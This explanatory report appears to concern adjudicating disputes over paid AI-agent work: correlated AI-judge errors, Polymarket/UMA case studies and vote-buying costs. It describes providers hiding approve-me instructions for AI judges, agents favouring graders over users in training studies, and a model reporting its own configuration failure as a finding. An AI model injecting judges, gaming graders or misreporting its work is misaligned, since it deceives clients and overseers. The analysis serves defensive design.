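In Kota's study, the correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. A majority of three independent models of the same quality would have been right about 91% of the time, but the actual majority was right 83% of the time.

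Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much AI judges' errors overlap, using nine models from seven developers. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct. The panel got 72.0% right, while its best member got 71.8%. About 94% would be expected from nine independent judges of the same quality. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

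Kohli converts these correlations into an effective number of votes with the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 amount to 2.18 effective votes. By the same formula, Kota's three models amount to about 1.4.

A unanimous verdict is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. When Kohli's nine models all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges who all agreed would have been right 99.99% of the time. Giving the better judges more weight, or combining the votes in other established ways, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

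These were short text puzzles, and Kohli deliberately included many on which people disagree. But *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a similar result for judges of product data. A panel of 21 judge configurations was worth about 2.6 independent votes. The average correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The panel still beat each of its members, so using a panel can be worthwhile. Adding a model from another developer helps more than adding another prompt for the same model.

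GenLayer is a blockchain project that has AI models rule on questions in ordinary language. It is designed to give each case to a small group of validators, the computers that process transactions. One validator proposes an answer using its AI model. The others use their own models either to produce an answer for comparison or to check the proposal against criteria set by the contract's developer. If a majority accepts the answer, it becomes final after a waiting period, during which anyone can appeal to a larger group by posting a bond.

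A larger group of models is harder to bribe, but it may not be much more accurate. At the correlation Kohli measured, five models are equivalent to 1.95 independent votes, eleven to 2.24 and a thousand to 2.55. An appeal from one set of models to a larger set therefore adds little accuracy unless it also brings in new evidence or a person.

### Judges that prefer AI work

AI judges may also share a bias in favour of AI work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better work by humans.

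Using a more capable model as a judge may not reduce its bias towards its own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, who found that more advanced models favoured their own work as much as less advanced models did, and sometimes more.

In the supplier job, the client might submit a summary written by an employee to show what "usable" should have meant. A judge running on the provider's model might still rate the provider's summary higher, so the provider should disclose which model it used, and the parties should choose a judge from another family. Removing author labels would also help, although a model may still favour a style like its own.

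A bad deliverable can also look convincing when the agent did not intend to deceive. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran in an earlier round of Epoch's tests. The model set the limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A judge reading the report would see a clear result supported by numbers, and would have to check the experiment's settings to find the mistake.

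Hong and colleagues also show why a high score is a poor trigger for payment. The leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

### Work written for the judge

A dishonest provider can write its deliverable to influence the judge, which is easier than doing the work. The crudest method is to hide an instruction in the file telling the judge to approve it. A provider can also pad a report with confident claims, long checklists and mentions of tests that nobody ran.

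Software can remove hidden text from the deliverable and mark the rest as evidence, so the judge is less likely to treat it as instructions. As a stronger safeguard, Sun and colleagues require each of the judge's findings to cite a check that the judge carried out, and software rejects any finding that cites a check that never took place. This makes a false report less persuasive, but a false document can still mislead a judge that opens it and accepts its contents as true.

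It is harder to prevent a provider from practicing against the judge. If the parties fix the judge in advance, as with Procedure Manifests, a dishonest provider can keep rewriting a bad summary until it passes. If the judge passes 8% of unusable summaries, and each version's chance of passing is independent, a provider that tries 20 versions has an 81% chance of finding one that passes. The parties could instead agree on a list of judges and draw one at random after delivery, although a bad summary that passes with one model will often pass with another.

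Training can teach agents to please graders even when their operators are honest. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run sided more with the grader.

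An agent doing paid work might aim for whatever the evaluator rewards, even when the client wants something else. The risk is greatest if the evaluator resembles the graders used in training, because the agent may already have learned which kinds of bad work they accept. A marketplace could check for this by having people review random samples of approved jobs. If the share of bad jobs in these samples rose over time, agents would probably be improving more at passing the evaluation than at doing the work.

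### Debate before a weaker judge

A judge may know much less about a job than the provider does. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two strong models argue for opposite rulings and a weaker model or a person decides between them. The hope is that an opponent will point out a flaw the judge would have missed.

In the supplier job, suppose the client's model compares the file with the company register and flags 120 records as wrong. The judge can pick ten of these at random and look them up, which takes a person about 20 minutes. If all ten are wrong, the file almost certainly missed its target, because a file with only 40 wrong records would produce that result less than once in 100,000 tries. This check is far more conclusive than the 100-record sample and costs about $7, a tenth as much.

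Experiments have found that debate can help a judge who has less information than the debaters. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Debate raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48% to 76% and of human judges from 60% to 88%. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) also found that debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but results were mixed when everyone had the same information. Disputes over an agent's job often involve a similar information gap, because the provider has the full log and the judge may have seen only parts of it.

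Kota tested a related method without assigned sides or a separate judge, in which the three models read each other's reasoning and then voted again. The final answers were right 76.11% of the time, compared with 82.93% for independent majority voting. Kota attributes the drop to confident models talking others out of correct answers, but only 88 of 3,567 individual answers changed, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. The models' answers before the discussion were already about six points less accurate than in the rest of the study, so something else, perhaps a different prompt, must explain most of the drop.

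The discussion did little to improve accuracy on the hard questions, however. In 58 cases the models disagreed at first and then reached a consensus, which was right 57% of the time. In another 129 they never agreed, and the majority was right 53% of the time. Kota contrasts this with earlier research in which discussion among three models raised accuracy on arithmetic from about 70% to 95%. A model can check each step of another's arithmetic, but it can't check an argument about whether the supplier summary is usable in the same way, so the more persuasive side may win.

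A dishonest debater can also build an argument so long and complicated that its opponent can't find the faulty step, even when the opponent can tell that the argument is wrong. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in 2020 and called it "obfuscated arguments". In a payment dispute, the richer party may also be able to afford a stronger debater. A marketplace could supply both sides with the same model, but then the two debaters would tend to overlook the same things. If both relied on the outdated company register, neither would tell the judge that 60 suppliers had moved.

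## Contested oracle rulings, case by case

UMA's token holders have a much longer record than AI judges of ruling on disputes with real money at stake. In five Polymarket cases between 2024 and 2026, either the losing side had a serious argument that the ruling was wrong or Polymarket agreed it was wrong.

A "Yes" share on Polymarket pays $1 if the market settles on "Yes" and nothing if it settles on "No", so a price of 9 cents implies roughly a 9% chance. Press reports usually measure these markets by trading volume, which counts a share again each time someone resells it, so less money depended on each ruling than the volume suggests. Proposers and voters usually appear only as wallet addresses, and their identities and bets are seldom clear.

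### The Barron Trump token, June 2024

The question was whether Barron Trump, a son of Donald Trump, had been involved in creating DJT, a Trump-themed cryptocurrency token. The answer would be "Yes" if a preponderance of the evidence available at noon on 23 June showed that he had, and "No" otherwise. Traders bet more than $1 million.

UMA's voters had little evidence to weigh. Neither Barron Trump nor the Trump campaign commented, and the most prominent witness was Martin Shkreli, a convicted felon who publicly insisted that Barron Trump was involved. The voters ruled "No" several times by an overwhelming majority, while "Yes" holders protested.

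Polymarket then overruled its own oracle, according to *Polymarket Says It's 'Conclusive' Barron Trump Was Involved in $DJT* (2024). On 27 June, Polymarket said it was "conclusive" that Barron Trump had been involved "in some way" and promised to refund the "Yes" holders, but it gave no evidence. The "No" holders had already won under UMA's ruling, so the refunds presumably came out of Polymarket's own money.

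UMA may still have applied the rules correctly. Involvement "in some way" is broader than involvement in the token's creation, and voters were supposed to ignore anything that emerged after 23 June. That cutoff excluded the screenshots of an associate discussing Barron Trump, which Shkreli posted on 26 June.

### The Ukraine minerals deal, March 2025

This market, on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with Donald Trump before April, drew about $7 million. The two governments had announced no agreement, but the price of "Yes" rose from 9 cents to $1 between 24 and 25 March, as Malwa reported in *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*.

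Someone proposed "Yes", someone else disputed it, and UMA's voters upheld the proposal. A trader who had bought "Yes" at 9 cents got back about eleven times that.

Polymarket had posted a clarification that "Yes" was premature because there was no mutual agreement. It later admitted the market had settled against this clarification but refused refunds because this "wasn't a market failure", according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

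Critics blamed one large holder, who they said had cast 5 million tokens, a quarter of the vote. Others replied that the regular voters had merely been negligent. Both explanations may be right. The winning answer needed half of all staked tokens under UMA's old threshold and 65% under the one it adopted during 2025. A quarter of the vote could not have carried "Yes" alone under either threshold, so many other voters must also have chosen "Yes", even though the deal didn't exist.

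### The Zelensky suit, June and July 2025

Traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. According to Protos' *Polymarket suitgate* (2025), a photograph or video of him in one taken between 22 May and 30 June would count, and the rules relied on a consensus of credible reporting.

At a NATO summit in The Hague on 24 June, Zelensky wore a black jacket, a collared shirt and trousers that seemed to match the jacket. DL News' *Polymarket bettors clash over $14m Zelenskyy suit dispute* reported that most news outlets that covered the outfit called it a suit. But UMA had already ruled that a similar outfit he wore in May was not a suit.

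Two proposals of "Yes" drew disputes, and voters called both premature. A third dispute produced the final "No". Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* gives the share of the vote for each answer:

| Date of dispute | "Yes" | "No suit yet" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 June | 7.26% | 92.74% | None |
| 30 June | 6.00% | 93.76% | 0.24% |
| 4 July | 5.44% | 1.30% | 93.25% |

The market settled on 8 July with a total volume of $242 million. More than 57% of that was traded in the last six days, after the period in the question had ended, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. Zelensky's clothes were already on record by then, so those traders were betting on how UMA's voters would rule. "Yes" never rose above 20 cents in the final window, and anyone who bought "No" at 80 cents or more made a modest profit.

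Polymarket announced on 1 July that a consensus of credible reporting had not confirmed that Zelenskyy wore a suit. One of its social media accounts had earlier called the outfit a suit. Protos' *Polymarket's $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today* reported that a user had discovered the company had since relabelled that account as community-run.

Supporters of "Yes" argued that under the rules the outcome depended on what the press thought, and that most of the press had called the outfit a suit. Supporters of "No" pointed to the unusual jacket, the missing tie and the May ruling. A menswear expert told *Wired* that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit, but that most people would not think of it as one.

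Losing traders accused large UMA holders of rigging the vote. UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur said there was no evidence of this. He also said that holders want honest rulings because a manipulated system would make their tokens worthless. This gives long-term holders a good reason to vote honestly, but the incentive is weaker for a holder whose bet is worth more than their tokens.

### Strategy's bitcoin sale, June 2026

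Polymarket ran a market on whether Strategy (formerly MicroStrategy), a company known for accumulating bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. On 1 June, the company disclosed in a US securities filing that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May for about $2.5 million.

The sale fell within the period but was announced a day after it ended. Proposers twice answered "No", and "Yes" holders disputed both proposals. Polymarket then added a note to the market's page stating that nothing had confirmed a sale within the time frame and that later confirmation "does not qualify". On 3 June, 98.6% of the voting power supported "No", according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

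Holders of "No" shares won a market with more than $60 million in trading volume. One losing trader had paid about $35,000 for 49,696 "Yes" shares, which would have paid out $49,696 if "Yes" had won. Another, willo2, claimed to have lost $500,000, partly because Polymarket had kept the market open on 1 June while traders were reading the filing.

Polymarket ran the same question with later deadlines, and those markets settled on "Yes" without a dispute, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026). So nobody seriously doubted that the sale happened. The two sides disagreed about whether the deadline applied to the sale or to the proof of it.

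The research arm of Galaxy, a cryptocurrency firm, argued that the original rules depended on whether the event happened, and that the note made them depend on whether it was confirmed. Willo2 argued that UMA's voters had to follow the note, even if they thought the result was ridiculous. In the minerals case, however, the voters went against one of Polymarket's notes, and the ruling stood.

The "Yes" side has the better argument because, on the ordinary meaning of the question, Strategy sold bitcoin by 31 May. If the proof also had to appear by then, a sale late that evening would almost never have counted.

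### The US–Iran peace deal, June 2026

Two weeks later UMA ruled on whether the United States and Iran had agreed to a "permanent peace deal" by 15 June. The rules required the agreement to explicitly indicate that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, and excluded temporary arrangements.

Donald Trump wrote on 14 June that the deal was "now complete", and Iran's Supreme National Security Council later confirmed that the two countries had finalised a memorandum of understanding. The memorandum declared an "immediate and permanent end of military operations" and committed both sides to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days. Trump signed it on 17 June.

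A losing bettor recalled in Ynet's *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* that somebody had asked for Polymarket's market on an Iran peace deal to be settled as "Yes" before the text of the deal was published. Others disputed that answer. By the morning of 17 June, more than 99% of the voting power was behind "Yes", according to The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026). The market's final outcome was "Yes".

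The published sums vary because Polymarket offered the same question with several deadlines and trading continued during the dispute. On 15 June, Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026) reported more than $345 million across all the deadlines. Ynet later reported a total of $478.9 million, including $177.4 million for the 15 June deadline.

The "Yes" holders were paid, and the losers complained that seven large holders, out of 565 voters, had supplied just over half of the vote. Polymarket left the ruling in place. Bettors said they had sent dozens of emails without a reply.

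Supporters of "Yes" relied on the memorandum's word "permanent" and the statements from both governments. Opponents replied that a document calling for a final agreement in 60 days could not itself be final. *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem* (Chepkova, 2026) lists another of the opponents' arguments, the reopening of the Strait of Hormuz for only 60 days. On 17 June, Trump told reporters that the United States might resume bombing if he disliked how things went.

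His remark and the attacks that followed don't settle the question, because the outcome under the rules depended on what the two governments had agreed by 15 June, not on whether the peace would last. Both readings of "permanent" are defensible.

The objection about the date is stronger. According to Ynet, the rules required an official signing by the deadline, or announcements by both governments that they had signed. By that standard, a "complete" deal that Trump signed two days late should not have qualified. But CTech's *Was the Iran deal real?*, another version of the same reporting, describes the alternative to a signing as unequivocal public confirmation by both governments. A voter could reasonably have decided that they had given it.

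### The July 2026 lawsuit

Two traders who lost in the Strategy market, William Wood and Thomas Bush, sued Polymarket in a New York state court on 3 July 2026. The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026) lists the defendants as two companies that do business as Polymarket, along with chief executive Shayne Coplan and chief marketing officer Matthew Modabber.

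Wood and Bush allege breach of contract, deceptive practices and false advertising. They want the $1 per share that "Yes" would have paid, plus further damages and an injunction. They point out in their complaint that the market's rules named information from Strategy as the main source for the result, and Strategy disclosed the sale in its own filing, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

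Polymarket could answer that UMA's voters made the decision. According to COIN360 (2026), the plaintiffs anticipate this defense by arguing that Polymarket controlled the rules, since it drafted the terms and issued the clarification. Polymarket had not responded publicly when the suit became public, and there appears to be no report of later steps in the case. Losers in the Iran market have also threatened to sue.

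If the plaintiffs win, Polymarket could have to pay the side that lost the ruling as well, though the payout on the blockchain would stand. A marketplace for agent jobs might face a similar claim if it wrote the standard order terms and then reinterpreted them during a dispute, even when an independent jury made the ruling.

### Ambiguous wording

It is clear whether nearly anything a head of state might wear counts as a "suit", and traders discovered the word's ambiguity only when Zelensky wore a borderline outfit. "Permanent" proved similarly ambiguous. So did "live" in a $59 million market on whether Polymarket would launch its US platform by the end of 2025, after the company opened the platform to a small group of testers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025).

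Conflicts between a market's wording and its intention are older than UMA and don't depend on token voting. The 2006 market on a North Korean missile had the same conflict as Augur's market on the US House, and TradeSports, the exchange that ran the missile market, made the ruling itself.

Wen and colleagues, who collected 558 disputed markets, argue instead that disputes come mainly from outside events, conflicting reports and late confirmation, and that the clarity of the rules plays no decisive role. Their evidence is that AI models could hardly predict disputes from the rules alone. But this could also mean that the models are bad at spotting ambiguity, or that a phrase becomes ambiguous only when an unusual case arises, as happened in the suit market when a vague word had to be applied to an unusual jacket.

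In the $500 job, the equivalent faults are "98%", which could refer to records or fields, and "usable". Polymarket Guide's *Bad Market Descriptions* describes two markets on the same event, one of which accepted a non-binding agreement while the other required formal documents. An agent that takes many similar orders could similarly apply one client's definition of a correct address to another client's file. Attaching a sample summary that the client would accept, and one it would reject, would probably prevent more disputes than a longer definition.

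An all-or-nothing payout makes ambiguity more expensive. In the last suit vote, UMA's voters could have split the money equally, which would have roughly matched the menswear expert's answer, but that option received 0.02% of the vote. A voter who expects everyone else to choose "Yes" or "No" also expects to lose stake by choosing an equal split. If a jury is supposed to consider awarding the provider $250, the order should state when to award that amount.

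### Evidence that arrives after the deadline

Strategy's filing came a day late, and any proof of Barron Trump's involvement came after the cut-off in the rules. A related timing problem delayed the resolution of a market with more than $115 million in volume on whether Ayatollah Ali Khamenei would be out as Iran's supreme leader by 28 February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Bettors in Limbo as Khamenei’s Time of Death Debated* (2026) reports that traders were still arguing on 3 March about the timeline of the attack.

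The Strategy and Iran rulings both follow from a single rule, which is to judge by what the parties had publicly confirmed before the deadline. UMA's voters refused to count a sale that took place on time but that Strategy had not announced by 31 May. They then counted a deal that the American and Iranian governments had announced by 15 June, although Trump signed it late. If the voters were applying that rule, the traders needed to know it before they bet.

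Suppose the supplier file is due on 31 May. The provider finishes at 11 p.m. that day, but its run log doesn't reach the evaluator until the next morning. The provider earns the $500 only if the deadline applies to the work rather than the proof. The order should contain two dates, one for finishing and a later one for submitting evidence. An ERC-8183 job has only one expiry, so the parties would have to set it later than the evidence date and put the finishing date in the job description.

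Some evidence will arrive after any reasonable deadline. The client might not learn that an address is wrong until a letter comes back a month later. Holding the $500 for a month would hurt every honest provider, so it is probably better to pay on time and let late discoveries affect the provider's reputation or a separate deposit.

### Rules clarified midway

According to Polymarket's *How Are Markets Clarified*, the platform reserves clarifications for circumstances nobody foresaw when it created the market. A company reporting a sale shortly after making it does not seem to qualify.

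Changing the rules harms people who have already acted on the old wording. *Polymarket Isn’t a Prediction Market for the Real World* points out that bettors bet according to one set of rules, but UMA's voters receive those rules with later additions. A trader who read the Strategy market's rules carefully in May could not have seen the sentence that decided the outcome, because it had not been added yet.

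The client is the most obvious party to abuse a clarification in an agent job, but the marketplace could do the same damage without taking sides. Suppose the provider delivers the summary as a text document, and the next day the marketplace announces that "usable" summaries must be spreadsheets. The provider would have made a spreadsheet for the same price if asked.

Requiring both signatures blocks this, but it leaves the dispute unresolved when the order has a real gap and the parties can't agree on how to fill it. The contract could then let either side withdraw on terms fixed in advance. If the work cost the provider $200, for example, the client could pay that amount instead of $500 or nothing. Clients might invent gaps to get work at cost, so an adjudicator would have to confirm that the order didn't cover the point.

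### Voters who follow the expected vote

Large majorities decided these cases: about 93% in the suit market, 98.6% in the Strategy market and more than 99% in the Iran vote when reporters checked. But UMA penalises minority votes, and several people told DL News that this leads token holders to vote as they expect others to vote, even when they believe otherwise. A large majority could therefore reflect either honest agreement or fear of the penalty.

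The suit votes show how hard it is to tell why a voter sided with the expected majority. After the May ruling, a voter who sincerely thought the June outfit was a suit had good reason to expect most others to vote "No". That voter might also have voted "No", either to protect their stake or because they believed similar cases should have similar outcomes. The second motive is respectable, and courts rely on it. Following precedent also helped traders predict the ruling, as shown by the price of "Yes", which stayed below 20 cents.

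An agent marketplace that publishes its rulings will create precedents too. If a jury rejects a two-page summary because the client wanted more detail, later jurors may expect each other to reject any two-page summary, even one for a client who asked for two pages. Publishing the reason with each ruling would make this less likely, because jurors could see which facts had mattered.

If a dispute goes to a second panel, its members should preferably not know how the first panel voted. Otherwise, later panels can simply repeat an early mistake. Withholding the vote may make rulings somewhat less consistent, but the purpose of a second panel is to find out whether other people reach the same answer.

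### Operator intervention

Polymarket refunded traders in the Barron Trump market and after the baseball error of July 2025, but not in the minerals market, where it also thought the ruling was wrong. Refunds in the minerals market would have been the most expensive. Traders had put a little over $1 million into the Barron Trump market and about $217,000 was at stake in the baseball market, compared with $7 million in the minerals market. Three cases are too few to establish that Polymarket refused because of the cost, but they show that traders couldn't have known in advance whether it would step in.

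When a jury wrongly rejects a good file, the operator of an agent marketplace will also be tempted to satisfy both sides by letting the client keep the refund and paying the provider $500 from its own funds. But a person who secretly controls both the client and the provider could stage a dispute, complain about the ruling, and collect $500 from the marketplace. A published policy should therefore limit these payments and require evidence that the ruling was wrong, which Polymarket did not give in the Barron Trump case.

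An operator can also influence the result without overruling the voters. The Defiant reported that Polymarket could not override the vote on Strategy's sale, but Polymarket told voters in its note which evidence to disregard.

Some critics want to remove the voters. The analyst Eric Conner praised Hyperliquid, a rival platform where the computers that run the blockchain settle markets automatically from a data source named in advance. Automatic settlement would prevent voters from protecting their own bets. It would not have settled the Strategy question by itself, because the program would still have needed a rule on whether a filing dated 1 June could prove a sale in May. In the supplier job, a program that reads the company register needs a similar rule for addresses that change after delivery.

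### Which cases show manipulation

A wrong or unpopular ruling is not evidence of manipulation. Showing that someone manipulated a vote for profit requires evidence that voters stood to gain from the answer, that they voted for it for that reason, and that the result would have been different without them. None of the five cases has public evidence on all three points.

| Case | Main causes | What the public evidence supports |
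|---|---|---|
| Barron Trump token | Evidence after the cut-off; operator intervention | UMA's "No" was defensible under the rules; no sign of manipulation |
| Ukraine minerals | Voters ignored the lack of an agreement, perhaps following a large holder | A wrong ruling; manipulation suspected but not proved |
| Zelensky suit | Ambiguous wording; reliance on an earlier ruling | A disputed reading; no proof of manipulation |
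| Strategy's sale | Evidence after the deadline; rules clarified midway | A badly specified question, made worse by the operator's note |
| Iran peace deal | Ambiguous wording; a dispute over the date | A disputed reading, with possible conflicts of interest |

The minerals case is the most suspicious, because the public facts gave voters no good reason to choose "Yes". Carelessness could still explain the "Yes" votes, since a voter with no bet who copied the large holder would have voted the same way as an accomplice.

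In the Iran case, a losing bettor's analysis linked at least three wallets that had bet on "Yes" to votes for "Yes". If the links are right, some voters were judging their own bets, which is a conflict of interest however they voted. But they may also have believed that "Yes" was correct, as many people without a bet could have. Finding out whether they changed the result would require subtracting their tokens and checking whether "Yes" still had 65% of the total stake.

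## Vote buying, collusion and judges with a stake

Losing traders often suspect that somebody bought the vote. They can't confirm this from the result alone, but they can use public data to estimate what buying the vote would cost. At UMA, that cost depends on the number of tokens voters have staked, the share of those tokens an answer needs to win, and the token price.

### The price of a UMA ruling

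By Lee's figures, UMA's voters had staked about 19.8 million tokens in mid-2026, and an answer needed 65% of them, or 12.9 million, to win. *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, a Barron's investigation (Devor, 2026), put the token's price at 51 cents in May. At that price, 12.9 million tokens cost about $6.6 million.

This assumes that the attacker buys tokens that are already staked. If the attacker bought unstaked tokens and staked them, each purchase would raise the total staked, and the attacker would need 36.8 million tokens, more than half of the unstaked tokens in circulation.

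| Aim | Tokens needed | Cost at 51 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Force an answer, buying from current stakers | 12.9 million | $6.6 million |
| Force an answer, staking newly bought tokens | 36.8 million | $18.8 million |
| Block every answer, buying from current stakers | 6.9 million | $3.5 million |
| Block every answer, staking newly bought tokens | 10.7 million | $5.4 million |

Purchases on this scale would drive up the price, so all four cost estimates are probably too low. *Increase SPAT to 65%*, the proposal that raised UMA's threshold from 50%, listed a higher cost of corruption among its benefits. The change made it more expensive to force an answer but cheaper to block one, because an attacker now needs just over 35% of the stake to stop a ruling, down from half.

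The cost of forcing an answer also falls when the token loses value or stakers leave. The token has lost 98% of its value since its peak of $33.77 in February 2021, when 12.9 million tokens would have cost $435 million. The return on staking rose from 16.8% to 20.7% after some holders withdrew in March 2026, which implies that the stake shrank by about a fifth. Lee proposed cutting the rewards by about a quarter. If stakers then left until the return was back at 20.7%, the cost would drop to about $4.8 million. Lee thought a large exit was unlikely because a similar cut in 2025 had not reduced the stake.

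### What the attacker could win

After the vote, the attacker still owns the tokens and can sell them. If the false ruling cut the token's price by 30%, an attacker who had spent $6.6 million would lose about $2 million. The attacker could cover that loss by buying 2.2 million "Yes" shares in the market at 10 cents each and then forcing a false "Yes", which would make a profit of about $2 million. If the tokens became worthless, the attacker would need 7.3 million such shares to break even.

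In most markets, buying that many cheap shares would make the price jump, but some markets are very large. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026) reports that bets on a ceasefire between the United States and Iran passed $170 million in April. An attacker could also target several markets at once. Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes*, citing another Bloomberg analysis, reports that UMA's process settled 230 disputed contracts that month, with more than $1 billion in trading volume. That is about 15 contracts per 48-hour round, and an attacker could add more by disputing correct answers twice, with a bond of about $750 each time. Trading volume overstates what an attacker could win, but $6.6 million is small compared with several large markets.

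Such an attack would probably work only once, because a run of absurd rulings would be obvious and UMA has an emergency procedure that can bypass the vote. Under new contracts that OpenZeppelin (2026) audited, Polymarket's administrators can also settle a market themselves.

A large existing holder can get a false ruling for less, because they already have the tokens and lose only the fall in their value. Someone with 10% of the stake holds about $1 million of tokens. If a false ruling cut the price by 30%, they would lose $300,000, but they would also need many other voters to vote the same way.

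If agent escrows used UMA, the $6.6 million stake would equal the price of about 13,000 supplier jobs. That is a reasonable margin for a small marketplace, provided the attacker loses the whole stake. If the attacker loses only 30% of it, the stake protects fewer than 4,000 jobs.

### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

An attacker can get votes by bribing voters as well as by buying tokens. In 2015 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described a bribe he called the P + epsilon attack. P is the reward a voter normally gets for being in the majority, and epsilon is a small extra. The briber promises to pay voters both, but only if they vote as asked and end up in the minority.

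Suppose the file in the supplier job is bad and seven jurors vote on it. Each juror earns $5 for voting with the majority and loses $20 otherwise. The provider promises to pay $26 to any juror who approves the file and is outvoted. That covers the $20 penalty and the missed $5 fee, plus an extra $1.

| The juror's vote | Most others reject | Most others approve |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | $5 | −$20 |
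| Approve, without the bribe | −$20 | $5 |
| Approve, with the bribe | $6 | $5 |

With the bribe on offer, a juror earns more by approving, whichever way most of the others vote. If the other six split evenly, the juror decides the case and earns $5 either way. So jurors who care only about money all approve, the bad file passes, and the provider collects $500 without paying any bribes.

Jurors have to believe the promise, so the provider needs money to back it. At most three jurors can vote to approve and still lose, so the provider would owe no more than $78. The provider can lock that sum in a smart contract that reads the votes and pays automatically.

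UMA's penalty is small, so the reserve is tiny compared with the price of the tokens. If the honest answer wins, the bribed voters hold at most 35% of the stake, or about $3.5 million. Compensating them for the 0.1% penalty and the winners' share they missed would take about $5,400, plus the extra. An attacker might therefore need a few thousand dollars instead of the $6.6 million it would take to buy the tokens.

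This is a worst case, because it assumes that voters have no other reason to be honest. Some people refuse bribes, and voters own tokens that a false ruling might devalue. But the risk to their tokens gives small voters little reason to refuse. If a false ruling cuts the token's price by 10%, a voter with $10,000 of tokens loses $1,000 whichever way they voted, and their vote is unlikely to change the ruling. A holder with 10% of the stake is much more likely to change it and has more to lose, so concentrated voting power gives some protection against this bribe.

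### Defences against the bribe

Jurors can turn the offer against the briber. If four of the seven reject the bad file and three approve it, the file fails and the provider owes $78. No juror gains by switching: one of the four would flip the ruling but still earn $5, and one of the three would earn $5 instead of $6. But the jurors have to agree on who votes which way, and if one of the four approved the file by mistake, the other three would lose $20 each.

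The client could offer a matching bribe for rejecting the file. Each juror would then earn $6 for voting with the minority and $5 for voting with the majority, so each would try to vote against the others. The provider would lose its advantage, but the payments would no longer give jurors a reason to vote truthfully.

Larger penalties force the briber to hold more money. If the penalty were $200 instead of $20, the briber would have to promise each juror $206 and hold $618 in reserve, which is more than the job is worth. However, the briber only risks losing the reserve if the bribe fails, and honest jurors would face the same $200 penalty whenever a majority got a case wrong.

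Appeals raise the reserve the provider needs without raising the penalty. Under Kleros' and Accord's rules, jurors on early panels lose money if the final ruling goes against them. If panels of three, seven and 15 all took the bribe and a last panel of 31 rejected the file by one vote, the provider would owe 40 jurors a total of $1,040, 25 of them on the early panels and 15 on the last. A token that can split, like Augur's, protects better against bribery, because honest holders can leave the bribed majority with a version nobody wants.

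The most direct defence against vote buying is to keep votes permanently secret, since a briber can't reward votes they can't verify. UMA hides votes only until the reveal, after which a bribery contract could read them. But permanent secrecy would make conflicts of interest harder to detect. Journalists discovered which UMA voters had bet on the answers by reading the public votes.

### Voters who have bet on the answer

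Voters who have bet on the outcome of a dispute can have a reason to vote dishonestly even if nobody bribes them. *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026), published in the Wall Street Journal in May, reports that nothing prevents UMA's token holders from ruling on their own bets. It describes a man in British Columbia who bet $567 that Israel and Hezbollah would not agree to a ceasefire, then learned that holders of a cryptocurrency would decide what counted as one.

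The Journal analysed blockchain data to identify those holders and linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts, according to *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026). An account alone is not a conflict, since its owner may have bet on something else. More seriously, the Journal found that in roughly one in five disputes, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome.

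Barron's got a much higher figure than the Journal. Devor drew a random sample of 50 Polymarket questions that UMA's voters had settled over four months, and found voters with live bets in 36 of them (72%). Every one of those votes matched the voter's bet. The true share is very likely between 58% and 83%, so chance can't explain the gap. The two publications may have covered different months, linked wallets in different ways, or set different minimum sizes for a stake.

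Both methods miss a voter who bets from an unconnected wallet, so the real number of conflicts could be higher. It could also be lower if some wallets were linked by mistake. Barron's used an AI coding tool to query the blockchain, which could also have introduced errors. Dow Jones, which publishes Barron's, has a data partnership with Polymarket, although Devor used only public data.

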